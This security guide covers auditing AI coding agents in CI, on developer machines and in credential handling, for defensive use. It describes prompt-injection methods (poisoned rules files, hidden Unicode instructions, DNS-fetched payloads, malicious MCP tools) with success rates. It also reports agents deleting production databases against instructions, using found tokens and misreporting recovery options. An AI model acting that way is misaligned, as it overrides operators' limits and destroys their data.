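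OpenAI used Codex to find duplicate issues in two passes that shared a workspace. Text in an issue could lead the agent to write instructions into AGENTS.md during the first pass. The second pass, which had more privileges, would then load them as trusted. This form of configuration-file injection needs no pull request because the agent itself creates the file. OpenAI split the passes into isolated jobs and documented the file as untrusted input. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, warns that other organisations with similar workflows may still be vulnerable.

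Removing secrets from one tool's environment isn't enough if the agent can still reach them another way. GitHub, Google and Anthropic all removed secrets from the environment of their agents' shell commands but left them in a process that the agent could still read, either through a command or with another tool. Anthropic adopted this measure partly in response to RyotaK's reports, and Microsoft then found that it didn't cover the file-reading tool.

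RyotaK called Anthropic very responsive, and Witts reports that the vendors have patched all of Novee's findings. Blocking a single command or file is quick and unlikely to disrupt customers, whereas Underhill describes Google's broader redesign as a breaking change, which may stop existing workflows from working. But RyotaK has reported about 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system and still advises against letting strangers start its jobs. Operators should install every patch but not assume that it will be the last.

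### Demonstrations and real attacks

All five disclosures describe demonstrations by researchers. According to PointGuard AI, nobody had confirmed widespread exploitation of Novee's attacks when they became public. The Hacker News (2026) found no public sign that anyone had used RyotaK's exact method against a live target.

Attackers have nevertheless used similar techniques. According to RyotaK, someone exploited a comparable misconfiguration in the workflow of Cline, a coding agent, on 17 February 2026. Later that month, an autonomous bot called HackerBot-Claw probed the GitHub workflows of Microsoft, Datadog and other organisations. The Hacker News reports that the bot also tried to manipulate a Claude-based reviewer with a poisoned configuration file, but Claude detected the attempt and refused.

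Microsoft began its own research after seeing injection attempts in public repositories. In one attempt, an issue that looked like a feature request led an agent to add invisible malicious code to a documentation page and open a pull request with the change. If a maintainer had merged the change, the page could have stolen visitors' login sessions. The repository was a fork of a well-known project, and Microsoft believes the attacker was using the fork to test which instructions worked.

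Public evidence of real attacks is limited, but it probably understates the problem. An attacker who steals an API key through a public comment may be able to delete the comment afterwards, and a false code review looks like an ordinary oversight.

### An audit in seven steps

The operator should begin with the workflow files, because an attacker can also read them if the repository is public. The early steps show whether a stranger's text can reach the agent, and the later steps show how much damage it could do.

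1. List the triggers of every workflow that runs an agent. The ones to examine first are `pull_request_target`, `issues` and `issue_comment`, which can bring outsiders' text together with secrets. The list should also include scheduled or manual jobs in which the agent fetches issues or comments, because a stranger may have written those too.

2. Find out who can start each job. Search for `allowed_non_write_users` and `allow-users`, and check whether automated accounts can get through. Anthropic's fixes for the flaws RyotaK reported are in version 1.0.94 of Claude Code Action. Some maintainers approve each run by hand, but as Isbarov and colleagues note, an approved run is as exposed as an automatic one. Whoever approves it has to read the contribution first, including any hidden text. Open access also costs money, since in their tests even a very long pull request whose instructions the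 agent refused used $0.32 of model time.

3. Check what each token permits, including any token that the job could obtain later. Anthropic's default workflow declared read-only access to code, but it could also request proof of its identity from GitHub (`id-token: write`). The action exchanged this proof for a second token that could change code and workflows, and an attacker who stole the right credentials could do the same. Tokens should cover only the repository that the job works on. The operator should also set `persist-credentials: false` in the checkout step, which otherwise leaves the repository token in a file on the runner. Isbarov and colleagues found that this stopped some thefts without harming the agents' reviews.

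4. List every secret on the runner, including those in the process that launches the agent. A job that sorts issues has no use for credentials that publish packages or control cloud servers. The model provider's key is harder to remove. Microsoft recommends a separate key for each workflow and environment, with alerts for unusual use. It also recommends what it calls the Agents Rule of Two, under which a workflow never has all three parts of the lethal trifecta, with the power to change things counted alongside the ability to send data out. If the agent's tools can reach the model key, even a job that only comments on strangers' issues breaks this rule.

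5. Compare the allowed tools with the task. An agent that labels issues needs no shell or web access. If a tool reads files, the operator should assume that it can read anything on the runner unless a test shows otherwise. The arguments matter as well. RyotaK found that a command for viewing issues could also contact an outside address, and Anthropic wrapped it in a script that accepts only an issue number.

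6. Identify every file that the agent loads as instructions, and who can change each one. This covers files in a pull request and files that an earlier stage of the job can write. Jobs that handle outsiders' contributions should not load instructions from either source. The operator should repeat this check after each update, because a new version may load more types of file.

7. Trace where the output goes. Comments, commits, logs and run summaries may all be public, and Claude Code Action used to publish a summary of each run by default. Meged advises following anything that the agent can influence to later stages with different privileges, as he told Help Net Security. Approvals belong on this list. If an agent's approval is enough to merge a pull request, a stranger who can mislead the agent can change the product without stealing any credentials.

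## Checking agents on developers' machines

An agent on a developer's laptop runs only when its owner or some software already on the machine starts it, whereas a stranger can start an agent in a CI pipeline by opening an issue. To attack a laptop, someone has to plant text where the developer or the agent will look. A successful attack reaches much more than it would in CI, because the agent normally has the developer's own permissions and can read SSH keys (which log in to servers), cloud credentials, saved browser sessions and files from unrelated projects. Anything the attacker installs also stays on the laptop, whereas GitHub discards its own runners after each job.

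The agent can also ask the developer to approve an action before taking it. This helps only if the agent asks about the right actions and the developer reads the requests.

### What the agent reads

In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) analysed eight widely used coding agents by intercepting their traffic and studying their code. They left the agents unnamed because the vendors were still handling the team's reports. The table shows which outside text reached the model.

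| What the agent reads | Who can write it | How it reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Rules files, which set a project's coding standards | Whoever wrote the repository or template | Automatically in all eight agents, seven of which don't tell the user |
| The contents of files | Authors of any code in the project | Three agents add whatever file the developer is viewing; the others add files they open |
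| File and folder names | The same authors | Three agents include a full listing in every request |
| Web pages, search results and issues | Almost anyone | Seven agents have a built-in tool that can fetch some of these |
| MCP tool descriptions | The server's author | Automatically in all eight, once the user connects the server |

File names are easy to overlook when checking an agent. Even a well-run project may include a folder of code from another team, and an attacker who controls that folder can put an instruction in the name of a file. The agent sends the file name to the model with the first request, so the instruction reaches the model even if the developer never opens the file.

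Attackers can also reach developers' machines through malicious packages. Coding agents often choose and install packages from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious npm Dependency Linked to AI Assisted Commit Targets Crypto Wallets* reports that ReversingLabs found a malicious npm package in an autonomous trading agent. The commit that added it in February 2026 reportedly listed Claude Opus as co-author. ReversingLabs says attackers increasingly design packages to appeal to coding assistants, which they can do with a convincing description and no hidden instruction.

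The text can also be outside a project. In October 2026, the company Forever Security described an instruction file in a Downloads folder that was written to make Codex install a malicious package, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026).

### How often a poisoned rules file works

In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built AIShellJack, a test framework that measures how often a poisoned rules file makes an agent run an attacker's commands. They took five rules files from a popular public collection and paired each with an open-source project. They wrote 314 payloads covering 70 techniques from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of how attackers behave on ordinary computer systems. Each payload described an action in neutral language and presented it as a required first step.

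For each test, the framework opened the project in an editor, asked the agent to tidy up the code according to the rules, and recorded its commands for up to three minutes. The researchers had turned off all requests for approval. In Cursor's Auto mode, which chooses the model itself, between 66.9% and 84.1% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the project. They compared editors and models on one TypeScript project:

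| Editor | Model | Share of 314 attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Auto mode | 83.4% |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% or 76.8% |
| Cursor | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

The paper gives two figures for Gemini in Cursor. The lower one is more likely to be right, because it and the paper's shares for failed attacks add up to about 100%.

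An attack counted as a success if the agent ran the target command, even if it didn't complete the attack. When the researchers checked a sample of successes by hand, the agent had completed the attack in 89.6% of them. The payloads counted as malicious varied widely in severity. Some only asked the agent to list the machine's environment variables, which does little harm unless the list is then sent to an outsider. Cursor's Auto mode followed 91.1% of the payloads that explored the machine, 68.2% of those that sought credentials and 55.6% of those that sent data out. The last figure comes from only nine payloads, each tried on five projects.

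The framing mattered much more than the developer's request. In a smaller test with 20 payloads, five versions of the developer's request each led to 15 to 19 successes. When the researchers removed the wording that made the action compulsory, the attack succeeded once or not at all. The WebMCP experiments showed a similar effect in tool descriptions.

*How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026), a follow-up to the study, calls the weakness a fundamental architectural flaw because it appeared in both editors and with every model. But both named models were much more resistant in Copilot than in Cursor, so the harness matters. The study doesn't show which part of Copilot was responsible.

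These versions date from mid-2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's products. They are still a good reason to treat a rules file as code, because a developer who turns on automatic execution relies entirely on the model to spot a bad instruction.

### Invisible rules and a payload outside the repository

An attacker can also use a rules file to corrupt the code an agent writes. Karliner (2025), in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, called this the Rules File Backdoor. Karliner's team at Pillar Security wrote instructions in invisible Unicode characters, so a person reading the file saw only ordinary coding advice, but the model also received the hidden text. When the team asked Cursor for a simple web page, it added a script from an attacker's site. The hidden text also included an instruction not to mention the script, and Cursor's reply did not mention it.

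Command approval wouldn't stop this attack, because the developer asked the agent to write the page. Reviewing the finished page could stop it, since the script is visible in the code. The demonstration shows that the method can work, but Karliner gives no success rate.

Cursor and GitHub told Pillar in March 2025 that the risk was the user's responsibility. It is reasonable to expect users to review code, but they can't review a rule they can't see. On 1 May, GitHub (2025) began showing a warning on its website when a file contains hidden Unicode text. Developers who clone a repository without viewing the file on the website won't see the warning, but some editors, including Visual Studio Code, highlight such characters by default.

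In June 2026, researchers at 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI, demonstrated an attack in which the harmful command was not in the repository at all. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, asked Claude Code to get a newly cloned project running, and it went through these steps:

1. The agent read the setup notes and installed the project's package.
2. The package refused to run and returned an error message naming the setup command.
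3. The agent ran that command to fix the error.
4. The command started a script, which looked up a text record in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book, and ran the contents as a command.
5. That command connected the laptop to the attacker's server and let the attacker control it with the developer's rights.

The attacker could change the final command at any time by editing the DNS record. Hall and Engelbrecht say the repository contained no malicious code and that no scanner would ever catch the attack. This seems too strong, because the script ran text from the internet as a command, which a careful reviewer would question and a scanner could look for. A developer who followed the setup notes by hand would also have run the attacker's command. The agent made the attack easier because it treated the error as routine and fixed it without examining the script.

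Approving the setup command wouldn't have helped much either, because the command itself looked harmless. Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show the contents of any script a command will run and anything the script downloads. Until agents do this, a developer has to read the scripts or run unfamiliar projects on a machine with nothing worth stealing.

### Malicious software that directs an installed assistant

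Sometimes the attacker's software gets onto the developer's laptop first and then uses the assistant. This is a supply-chain compromise in which the assistant's tools may do part of the damage.

An early case was version 1.84.0 of the Amazon Q extension for Visual Studio Code, in July 2025. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), an attacker used a GitHub token with more access than it needed to add malicious code to the extension's repository, and the code went into a release. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025) says the code was designed to call Amazon's command-line assistant when the extension started. AWS had already distributed the extension to customers, but the attack failed because the attacker had made a syntax error. AWS says the code changed no customer's environment. AWS is describing its own product, but INCIBE's record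 also calls the code inert.

The Nx compromise did far more harm. Nx, a set of tools for building software, is installed about six million times a week. Strumpflohner writes in *S1ngularity*, the project's own account, that attackers published malicious versions on 26 August 2025, which stayed available for four hours. The attackers had stolen the publishing token through script injection in the title of a pull request, without using an agent.

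On each victim's machine, the malware collected environment variables and access tokens and posted them in a public repository under the victim's GitHub account. It also looked for Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. It started any it found, with permission checks off, and told them to list files that might contain secrets. It then uploaded the listed files.

Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that the assistants helped to steal files in under a quarter of cases. More than 1,700 users had secrets published, and Wiz collected data on over a thousand cases. About half of the victims had at least one of the assistants. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, especially after the attackers changed the prompt to describe the work as penetration testing. Almost a quarter of the Gemini attempts failed because the program restricted itself to the project's folder. Some installations of Claude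 also would not run in the dangerous mode until a person accepted it.

The files the AI assistants found contained fewer than 100 different working secrets, while the attack as a whole exposed more than 2,000. Most of the damage therefore came from ordinary code, and a developer without any AI assistant could still have lost a GitHub token. Attackers later used stolen tokens to make more than 6,700 private repositories public. AI added little to this attack, although a better prompt or an assistant that followed instructions more reliably could have made it add more.

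In late February 2026, attackers tried the method again with an extension for Trivy, a security scanner. When a developer opened a project, the extension silently started five coding agents with options that bypassed their permission systems. *AI Agent Backdoors Trivy Security Scanner, Weaponizes a VS Code Extension* attributes the attack to HackerBot-Claw, the bot that probed GitHub workflows that month. Aviatrix lists versions 1.8.12 and 1.8.13 as compromised and says the Open VSX registry removed the code on 28 February. However, NVD's *CVE-2026-28353 Detail*, the official US record, lists only 1.8.12.

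Other malware waits for the developer to start the assistant. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026) describes SANDWORM_MODE, a group of 19 npm packages, some with names resembling Claude Code. The malware added its own MCP server to the settings of Claude Code, Cursor and other assistants. The server offered three harmless-looking tools with hidden instructions for the assistant to read SSH keys and other credentials. Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) reports that this stage began two to four days after infection, which would make it harder to connect the new server with the package. But the assistant runs normally in this case, so a request for approval could still alert the developer.

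In July 2026, GMO Flatt Security found a worm in several packages from AsyncAPI, some of them downloaded millions of times a week. The worm changed the settings of Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini and Visual Studio Code so that opening an infected repository would run it again, according to @IT's *npmサプライチェーン攻撃は新段階に ClaudeやCursorを狙う自己増殖マルウェアの正体* (2026). This did not require misleading a model. The attackers had published the packages through the project's genuine pipeline, so the packages carried valid proof of origin. Nx's maintainers had noticed the attack on their project partly because that proof was missing.

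An AI tool can also carry malware that does not use the model. On 29 October 2026, a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension was on Cursor's marketplace for about 11 hours. OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) found that the copy installed a key and a hidden connection for remote access. The report initially said the copy came from Open VSX, but according to Cursor's notice, the affected versions, 2.1.312 and 2.1.313, were on its own marketplace. An Anthropic employee said the official channels were unaffected. Restricting the agent's tools would not have stopped the malware, because it ran as part of the editor.

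### Approval prompts

An approval prompt can stop an unwanted action even when the model has been completely misled. Six of the eight agents in *Takedown* prompted the user to approve terminal commands by default. One did so only if the user turned approval on. Another relied on the model's output to determine whether a command needed approval, so an attacker's text could instruct the model to mark a command as not needing it.

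An agent may also be able to change the setting that makes it ask for approval. One of the eight agents kept this setting in the project folder, where it could edit files without permission. Lee, Kim and colleagues put instructions on a web page, and when the agent fetched the page, it turned off approval and ran their command. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* lists a similar flaw in the Amp coding agent, which has since been fixed. The harness should keep such settings where the agent can't change them.

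Extensions can also let an agent use tools without the user's approval. One agent let each extension set whether its tools needed approval, and seven of the ten most-installed extensions with such tools didn't ask for it. One of the seven provided a web search tool from Microsoft, even though the agent always asked before using its own tool for fetching web pages.

Approval fatigue, the habit of accepting requests without reading them, is harder to assess. Liu and colleagues turned approval off because, they say, developers often do so to save time. *Takedown* focuses on attacks that never trigger an approval prompt. Neither study measured how often people accept requests they should refuse.

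An approval rate alone wouldn't show whether developers read an agent's requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and two are malicious. A developer who reads every request and refuses only those two has an approval rate of 99.8%, while one who approves everything without reading has a rate of 100%. An operator can test whether prompts work by occasionally inserting a harmless request that is obviously unrelated to the task and counting how many developers refuse it. Asking less often about routine actions should also help developers pay attention, provided the actions that no longer need approval are safe.

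### Command allowlists

An allowlist lets the agent run certain commands without asking, so the developer sees fewer prompts. It can fail if the harness incorrectly determines what a command will do. Shells let users combine several commands in one line, and four of the eight agents in *Takedown* had incomplete checks for this. Two didn't check at all, because they relied on other forms of approval. The other two asked the user whenever a line contained special characters, which is safer but produces more prompts.

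One agent checked only whether an allowed command's name appeared somewhere in the command line. An attacker could run a forbidden command by adding an allowed name where the shell would ignore it. The harness should work out which programs will run and ask the user about anything it can't interpret.

Even an accurate allowlist is only as safe as the commands on it. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) acknowledged that commands for searching and displaying files could run without confirmation and expose the assistant to a malicious file's instructions. Searching files can bring outside text to the model, even though it looks safe because it changes nothing.

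Attackers can avoid the terminal. Liu and colleagues told Cursor's agent to put the harmful action in the project's source code instead, and it did so in 277 of 314 tests (88.2%). The action runs the next time the developer runs the program, usually without a prompt. The best protection would be for the developer to read the changes first.

### Trusted folders and local sandboxes

Many editors ask whether the user trusts a folder when they first open it, and limit what the project's files can do if the user says no. This can stop a malicious project from running commands as soon as it opens, but developers have to say yes to do most real work. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw in which commands in a project's configuration files could run automatically once the user trusted the folder. Liu and colleagues also cite flaws in Claude Code and Copilot that let commands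 run before the user was asked.

The question also comes too early to help against an attack like the AsyncAPI worm. The developer may have trusted the repository months earlier, when it was clean, and an editor that saved the answer would not normally ask again after the worm changes the settings.

Some agents limit their file tools to the project folder. Gemini's limit stopped many of the attempts in the Nx attack, but *Takedown* found that three agents could read files elsewhere on the machine without approval, and one could write to them. In all but one of the agents with file tools, a symbolic link (a file that points to another location) could lead the agent outside the folder. A terminal command can also bypass the limit unless the operating system enforces it.

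A local sandbox provides that enforcement. The developer can run the agent in a container, an isolated environment with access only to the files the developer provides. One agent in *Takedown* used a Linux feature to block its commands from the network, although this also blocked legitimate downloads. In the 0DIN attack, blocking all outgoing connections would have prevented the attacker from taking control. If the sandbox had allowed only DNS lookups, the script could still have fetched its command, but the final connection would have failed.

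A sandbox can't protect credentials that the developer puts inside it. It also doesn't help if the developer later runs the agent's code outside it, or if malware starts the agent without it. The tampered Trivy extension started Codex this way, with unrestricted access. A sandbox is still the strongest of these four controls because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement or on anybody reading a prompt.

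### A check of one workstation

The early steps check for signs that someone has already tampered with the machine, because tampering would make the later tests unreliable. If any of these steps finds something suspicious, the developer should stop using the agent and save the evidence before deleting anything.

1. **List every agent and AI extension**, with its version and where it came from. Command-line assistants count even if nobody uses them, since malware can start them. Remove the unused ones. Look for the compromised versions of the Amazon Q, Trivy and Claude Code extensions, and check that Language Servers for AWS, which the Amazon Q plug-ins use, is at least version 1.65.0.

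2. **Check for packages from known attacks.** Nx's advisory lists the affected versions, and a project's lock file records which versions it installed. Strumpflohner also recommends looking in GitHub's security log for repositories that nobody meant to create, and in the shell's startup files for an unexpected shutdown command.

3. **Review everything that starts automatically.** This includes Git hooks, which are scripts that run during ordinary work on a repository, as well as editor tasks, hooks in the assistant's settings and the keys that permit remote login. SANDWORM_MODE installed a malicious Git hook so that it could return after a clean-up.

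4. **Compare the connected MCP servers and extension tools with what the developer remembers installing.** Each assistant has its own list, so a server missing from Cursor may still be in Claude Code. Investigate any server that nobody can explain.

5. **Read the rules and memory files**, both in projects and in the assistant's own folders. Use an editor that shows hidden characters. The repository's history will show who changed a rules file and when. Check for stray instruction files in any other folder the agent works in, such as Downloads.

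6. **Find the approval mode of every agent.** Look at the settings for the whole machine and for each project, because a project's settings may override the others. Turn off automatic execution wherever the agent reads outside content, unless it runs in a sandbox. Remove allowlisted commands that can start other programs or contact the internet.

7. **Test the limits with harmless files.** Create a file with a made-up secret outside the project, ask the agent to read it, and then try again through a symbolic link inside the project. Ask the agent to change its own approval setting, and to run a harmless command that isn't on the allowlist together with one that is. Record which requests produce a prompt and which simply succeed. Repeat the test after major updates.

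8. **Set up a separate place for unfamiliar repositories**, such as a container or a virtual machine without personal files, browser sessions or real credentials. Read setup scripts before the agent runs them, and look for anything that downloads text and executes it. Review the agent's changes before running the project on the main machine.

9. **List the credentials the agent can still reach**, including those in environment variables and in the settings of other programs. The scope and lifetime of each one will determine how much an attacker could do with it.

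## Checking the credentials an agent can reach

The credentials an agent can reach largely determine how far an incident spreads. If a poisoned file misleads an agent on a machine that holds only a token for reading one repository, the attacker can learn what is in that repository. If the machine also holds an administrator's key to the company's cloud account, the company could lose every server and database in the account.

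This harm can happen in two ways. The agent may use a credential wrongly because someone misled it or it made a mistake, in which case stopping the agent prevents further damage. Or an attacker may obtain the credential and use it from another computer, which the attacks on CI runners would have allowed. The attacker then no longer needs the agent, so someone has to revoke the credential. Shutting the agent down, switching to a better model or adding approval prompts doesn't help.

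### Credentials nobody meant to supply

An operator gives an agent some credentials on purpose, such as a database password for an agent that writes sales reports. The agent can often reach other credentials, because programs store theirs where anything running under the same user account can read them.

| Place | What is usually there | How the agent can reach it | How to keep the agent away from it |
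|---|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | Access tokens and database passwords | The agent's commands inherit them | Start the agent with only the variables it needs |
| Configuration files | Tokens for cloud accounts, package registries and hosting companies | Its file and shell tools run with the user's rights | Run it in a container without the user's personal folders |
| Saved logins | Browser sessions and command-line programs that are already logged in | It can run the program or use the browser | Give it a separate user account and browser profile |
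| Cloud identity services | Temporary credentials for a cloud server's own account | Programs on the server can usually request them from a local address | Block that address, or give the server's account few permissions |

Saved logins and cloud identity services are easy to miss. If a developer has logged in to a cloud provider's command-line program, the agent can use the program without seeing a password. On a cloud server, the credential may not be in any file, because the identity service issues it on request. The operator therefore needs to search the disk for secrets and also find out what the agent could do from where it runs.

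### Acting as the user or under a separate identity

An agent can act under its user's identity, in which case other services treat its requests as the user's own. Or it can have a separate identity, such as a machine account, with its own permissions.

Suppose a company's payroll assistant has its own account, which can read every salary. An employee asks the assistant what her manager earns. The assistant's account is allowed to see that salary, so the payroll system returns it, and only the model's judgement keeps it from the employee. This is a confused deputy problem. OWASP advises operators to check that the person who submitted the prompt is authorized to take the action. If the assistant used the employee's identity instead, the payroll system would do this check itself and refuse the request.

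Running an assistant under the user's identity doesn't protect against an attacker who is someone else. The head of human resources is allowed to read every salary, so a stranger's email that misleads the assistant while it is working for her could still get the figures out. The assistant could also open disciplinary records and everything else she can, even if it only needed the payroll. OWASP calls it implicit privilege escalation when an agent inherits excessive permissions from a user's session. The payroll system's log also may not distinguish her actions from the assistant's.

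A separate identity makes it easier to limit an agent to its task, recognise its actions in a log and cut off its access without locking anyone out. If the agent serves several people, though, it needs the authorisation check that the payroll example lacked. The best arrangement allows an action only if the user may take it and the agent's task includes it.

OAuth can approximate this. It is a standard that lets a user authorise a program to act in their account on another service without giving it their password, and the user can limit the program's permissions. Railway, which hosts applications and databases, uses OAuth for its MCP server. According to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the user signs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent's software can access, and the software receives short-lived tokens.

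### The Replit deletion

Replit is a platform where people build applications by describing them to an agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was using it to build an application for members of SaaStr, the community he founded for people in the software business. He had declared a "code and action freeze", during which the agent was supposed to change nothing. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters in its account of the incident. On the ninth day of the project, Lemkin discovered that the agent had deleted the live database.

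The database held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Tom's Hardware reports that these figures come from the agent's admission, so they are less certain than the deletion, which Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed. The agent's other statements were unreliable. It said it had destroyed "months of work", though SaaStr says the project was nine days old. It also told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back to an earlier state. Nolan (2025) reports in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that Lemkin then recovered the data manually.

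The deletion was possible because the freeze existed only as an instruction in the conversation, and the agent's database connection could still delete records. SaaStr says Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze. The application also used one database for both development and live data, which SaaStr's team had not realised. The agent wrote that it had panicked when its database queries came back empty, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour isn't reliable evidence of the cause.

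Replit soon announced that it would automatically separate development and production databases. According to its current documentation, programs find the database through an environment variable called `DATABASE_URL`, which points to the development database in the agent's sessions and to the production database in the published application. If Replit had set things up this way in July 2025, the agent's commands would presumably have emptied a development database and left the live records alone, even if the model had behaved no better.

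Separation wouldn't have made the agent obey the freeze or describe the recovery options correctly. To address the false claims about recovery, Replit also gave the agent access to its internal documentation. It promised a planning mode where the agent can discuss changes but not make them. SaaStr welcomed this mode but doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

The agent can now look at production data only through a read replica, a copy that accepts no changes. But its changes to the development database can still reach production when the user publishes a new version. If the agent has removed a column, for example, publishing removes it from the production database too. Replit first flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy and waits for approval. If the agent has renamed a column, the user has to confirm the rename, or the data in it is lost. A user who approves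 changes without reading them could lose live records.

There could be another gap if the user stores the connection details for an outside database among the application's secrets, which the agent can check. Replit's restriction covers its own production databases and would not necessarily protect the outside one.

### The PocketOS deletion and other cases in 2026

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was working in a separate staging environment, where developers test changes, but it found a credential that nobody had given it and used it to delete the production data.

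In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Crane describes an incident involving Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. The agent encountered a credential mismatch during a routine task and set out to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the company's data. It searched for a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token also permitted deletions. The agent deleted the production volume with a single request, which Crane says took nine seconds.

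PocketOS had written safety rules into the project's configuration, and the agent later listed the rules it had broken. Crane concludes that a system prompt can only advise a model, and that tokens and the services that accept them have to enforce the limits. The incident supports him on this point, since the agent broke the rules without an attacker's involvement.

Crane writes that every Railway token is effectively unlimited. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, replies that customers could already limit a token to one project and environment, and that PocketOS's token had the broadest scope available. He concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious.

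Even a narrower Railway token might not have saved the database. A commentary in The Daily WTF points out that the narrowest kind could still do anything within its environment. A token for managing PocketOS's live domains would have needed access to production, where it could also have deleted the volume. PocketOS needed a token that could only change domains, which Railway didn't offer.

The most recent backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old. On the Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the data a few days later (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*).

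Railway's dashboard had always delayed volume deletions for 48 hours, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Railway (2026) has since added the same delay to the API. Abdelwahab says the problem can't recur, which seems fair for instant, irreversible volume deletions. But the delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion within 48 hours, and it doesn't stop an agent from overwriting records or copying them elsewhere.

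He also claims that an agent can't go rogue when it uses Railway's MCP server, because the server offers only a fixed set of tools. That claim is too strong, because an agent with the MCP server could still contact Railway directly if a broad token were on the machine, as the PocketOS agent did using a token from a file.

Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports another deletion, in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one and destroyed a database that backups only partly restored. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. The count can't show how often such damage happens, and Cyera sells protection against it.

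### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025, attackers stole data from hundreds of companies through an AI product without having to trick its model. The product, Salesloft's Drift, is a chat agent that talks to potential customers on a company's website. Companies connect it to services such as Salesforce, where they keep customer records, and Drift holds an OAuth token for each connection.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, attackers gained access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025 and downloaded material from several repositories. They then got into Drift's Amazon Web Services environment and stole the tokens for customers' connections.

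According to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report from Google's threat intelligence group, the attackers used the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August to export large amounts of data from Salesforce. They then searched the data for more credentials, including passwords and keys to Amazon's cloud. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens. Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

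The stolen data did contain more credentials. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, searched its share of the data and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens. It saw no suspicious activity involving them but replaced them all. The full reach of a stolen token is hard to predict from its permissions. A token might only allow reading customer records, but if a customer has pasted a password into a support case, the token also gives access to whatever the password opens.

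Under the four questions for classifying incidents, this was identity theft. Even a customer that had thoroughly tested Drift's chat agent against prompt injection could have lost its records.

The scope of the tokens limited some of the damage. The attackers also stole tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail at a very small number of organisations or individuals using Google Workspace. They could reach only the accounts specifically connected to Drift, not other accounts in the same company.

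### Comparing the remedies

Remedies that work well against a mistaken agent can be useless against a thief, and the reverse is also true.

| Remedy | How it works | If the agent misuses the credential | If an attacker steals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | The service limits the credential to certain data and operations | The harm stays within those limits | The same limits apply to the attacker |
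| Short lifetime | The credential expires after minutes or hours | Little help, since a deletion takes seconds | The attacker has less time, unless they can renew it |
| Identity federation | A service checks which job is running and issues it a temporary credential | Helps only if the credential has a narrow scope | There is no permanent key to steal |
| Proxy | A separate program adds the secret to requests after they leave the agent | Helps only if the proxy checks what each request does | The agent can't reveal a secret it never holds |
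| Read-only database role | The database rejects every change | The agent can't delete data but can still disclose it | The attacker can copy data but not alter it |
| Separate backups | The agent's credentials don't work on the backups | The operator can restore what the agent deleted | The operator can restore data but can't undo the theft |

Narrow scope is the most widely useful measure because it limits both kinds of harm. The PocketOS case shows that the operator has to check what a token can do as well as where it works. Many services let customers choose which projects a token covers but not which operations it allows there. In that case, the operator can keep the token off the agent's machine or route the agent's requests through a proxy that permits only the necessary operations.

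**A short lifetime** mainly helps when an attacker finds a token some time after it leaks. A token that lasts an hour is worthless to an attacker who finds it in a log a month later. But an OAuth connection commonly has two tokens, an access token that expires fairly soon and a refresh token that its holder can exchange for a new access token. Salesloft had to revoke both kinds after the Drift theft. An operator who asks a vendor how long its tokens last should ask about both, because someone with a working refresh token may be able to keep renewing access until somebody revokes it.

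**Identity federation** replaces a permanent key stored on the runner or in the repository's settings with proof of identity. When a CI job starts, the hosting service can issue a signed statement that names the repository and workflow. The job sends this statement to the cloud provider, which checks the signature and compares the details with a rule set by the operator. If they match, the provider returns a short-lived credential. However, a misled agent inside an approved job may also be able to request the credential. The rule should name the particular workflow that needs access, and the operator should run the agent in a different workflow if possible.

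**A proxy** keeps the secret out of the agent's reach. Suppose an agent needs to look up orders on a shop's server. It sends each request without a key. The proxy checks that the request is going to the right server and only reads orders, then adds the key and passes the request on. An attacker who completely controlled the agent could make it look up orders but couldn't make it publish the key. This works only if the agent can't read the proxy's files or memory. Several vendors of CI agents left secrets in a neighbouring process that the agent could read. If the proxy added the key without checking what each request does, the key would stay secret, but an attacker could use the agent to change orders.

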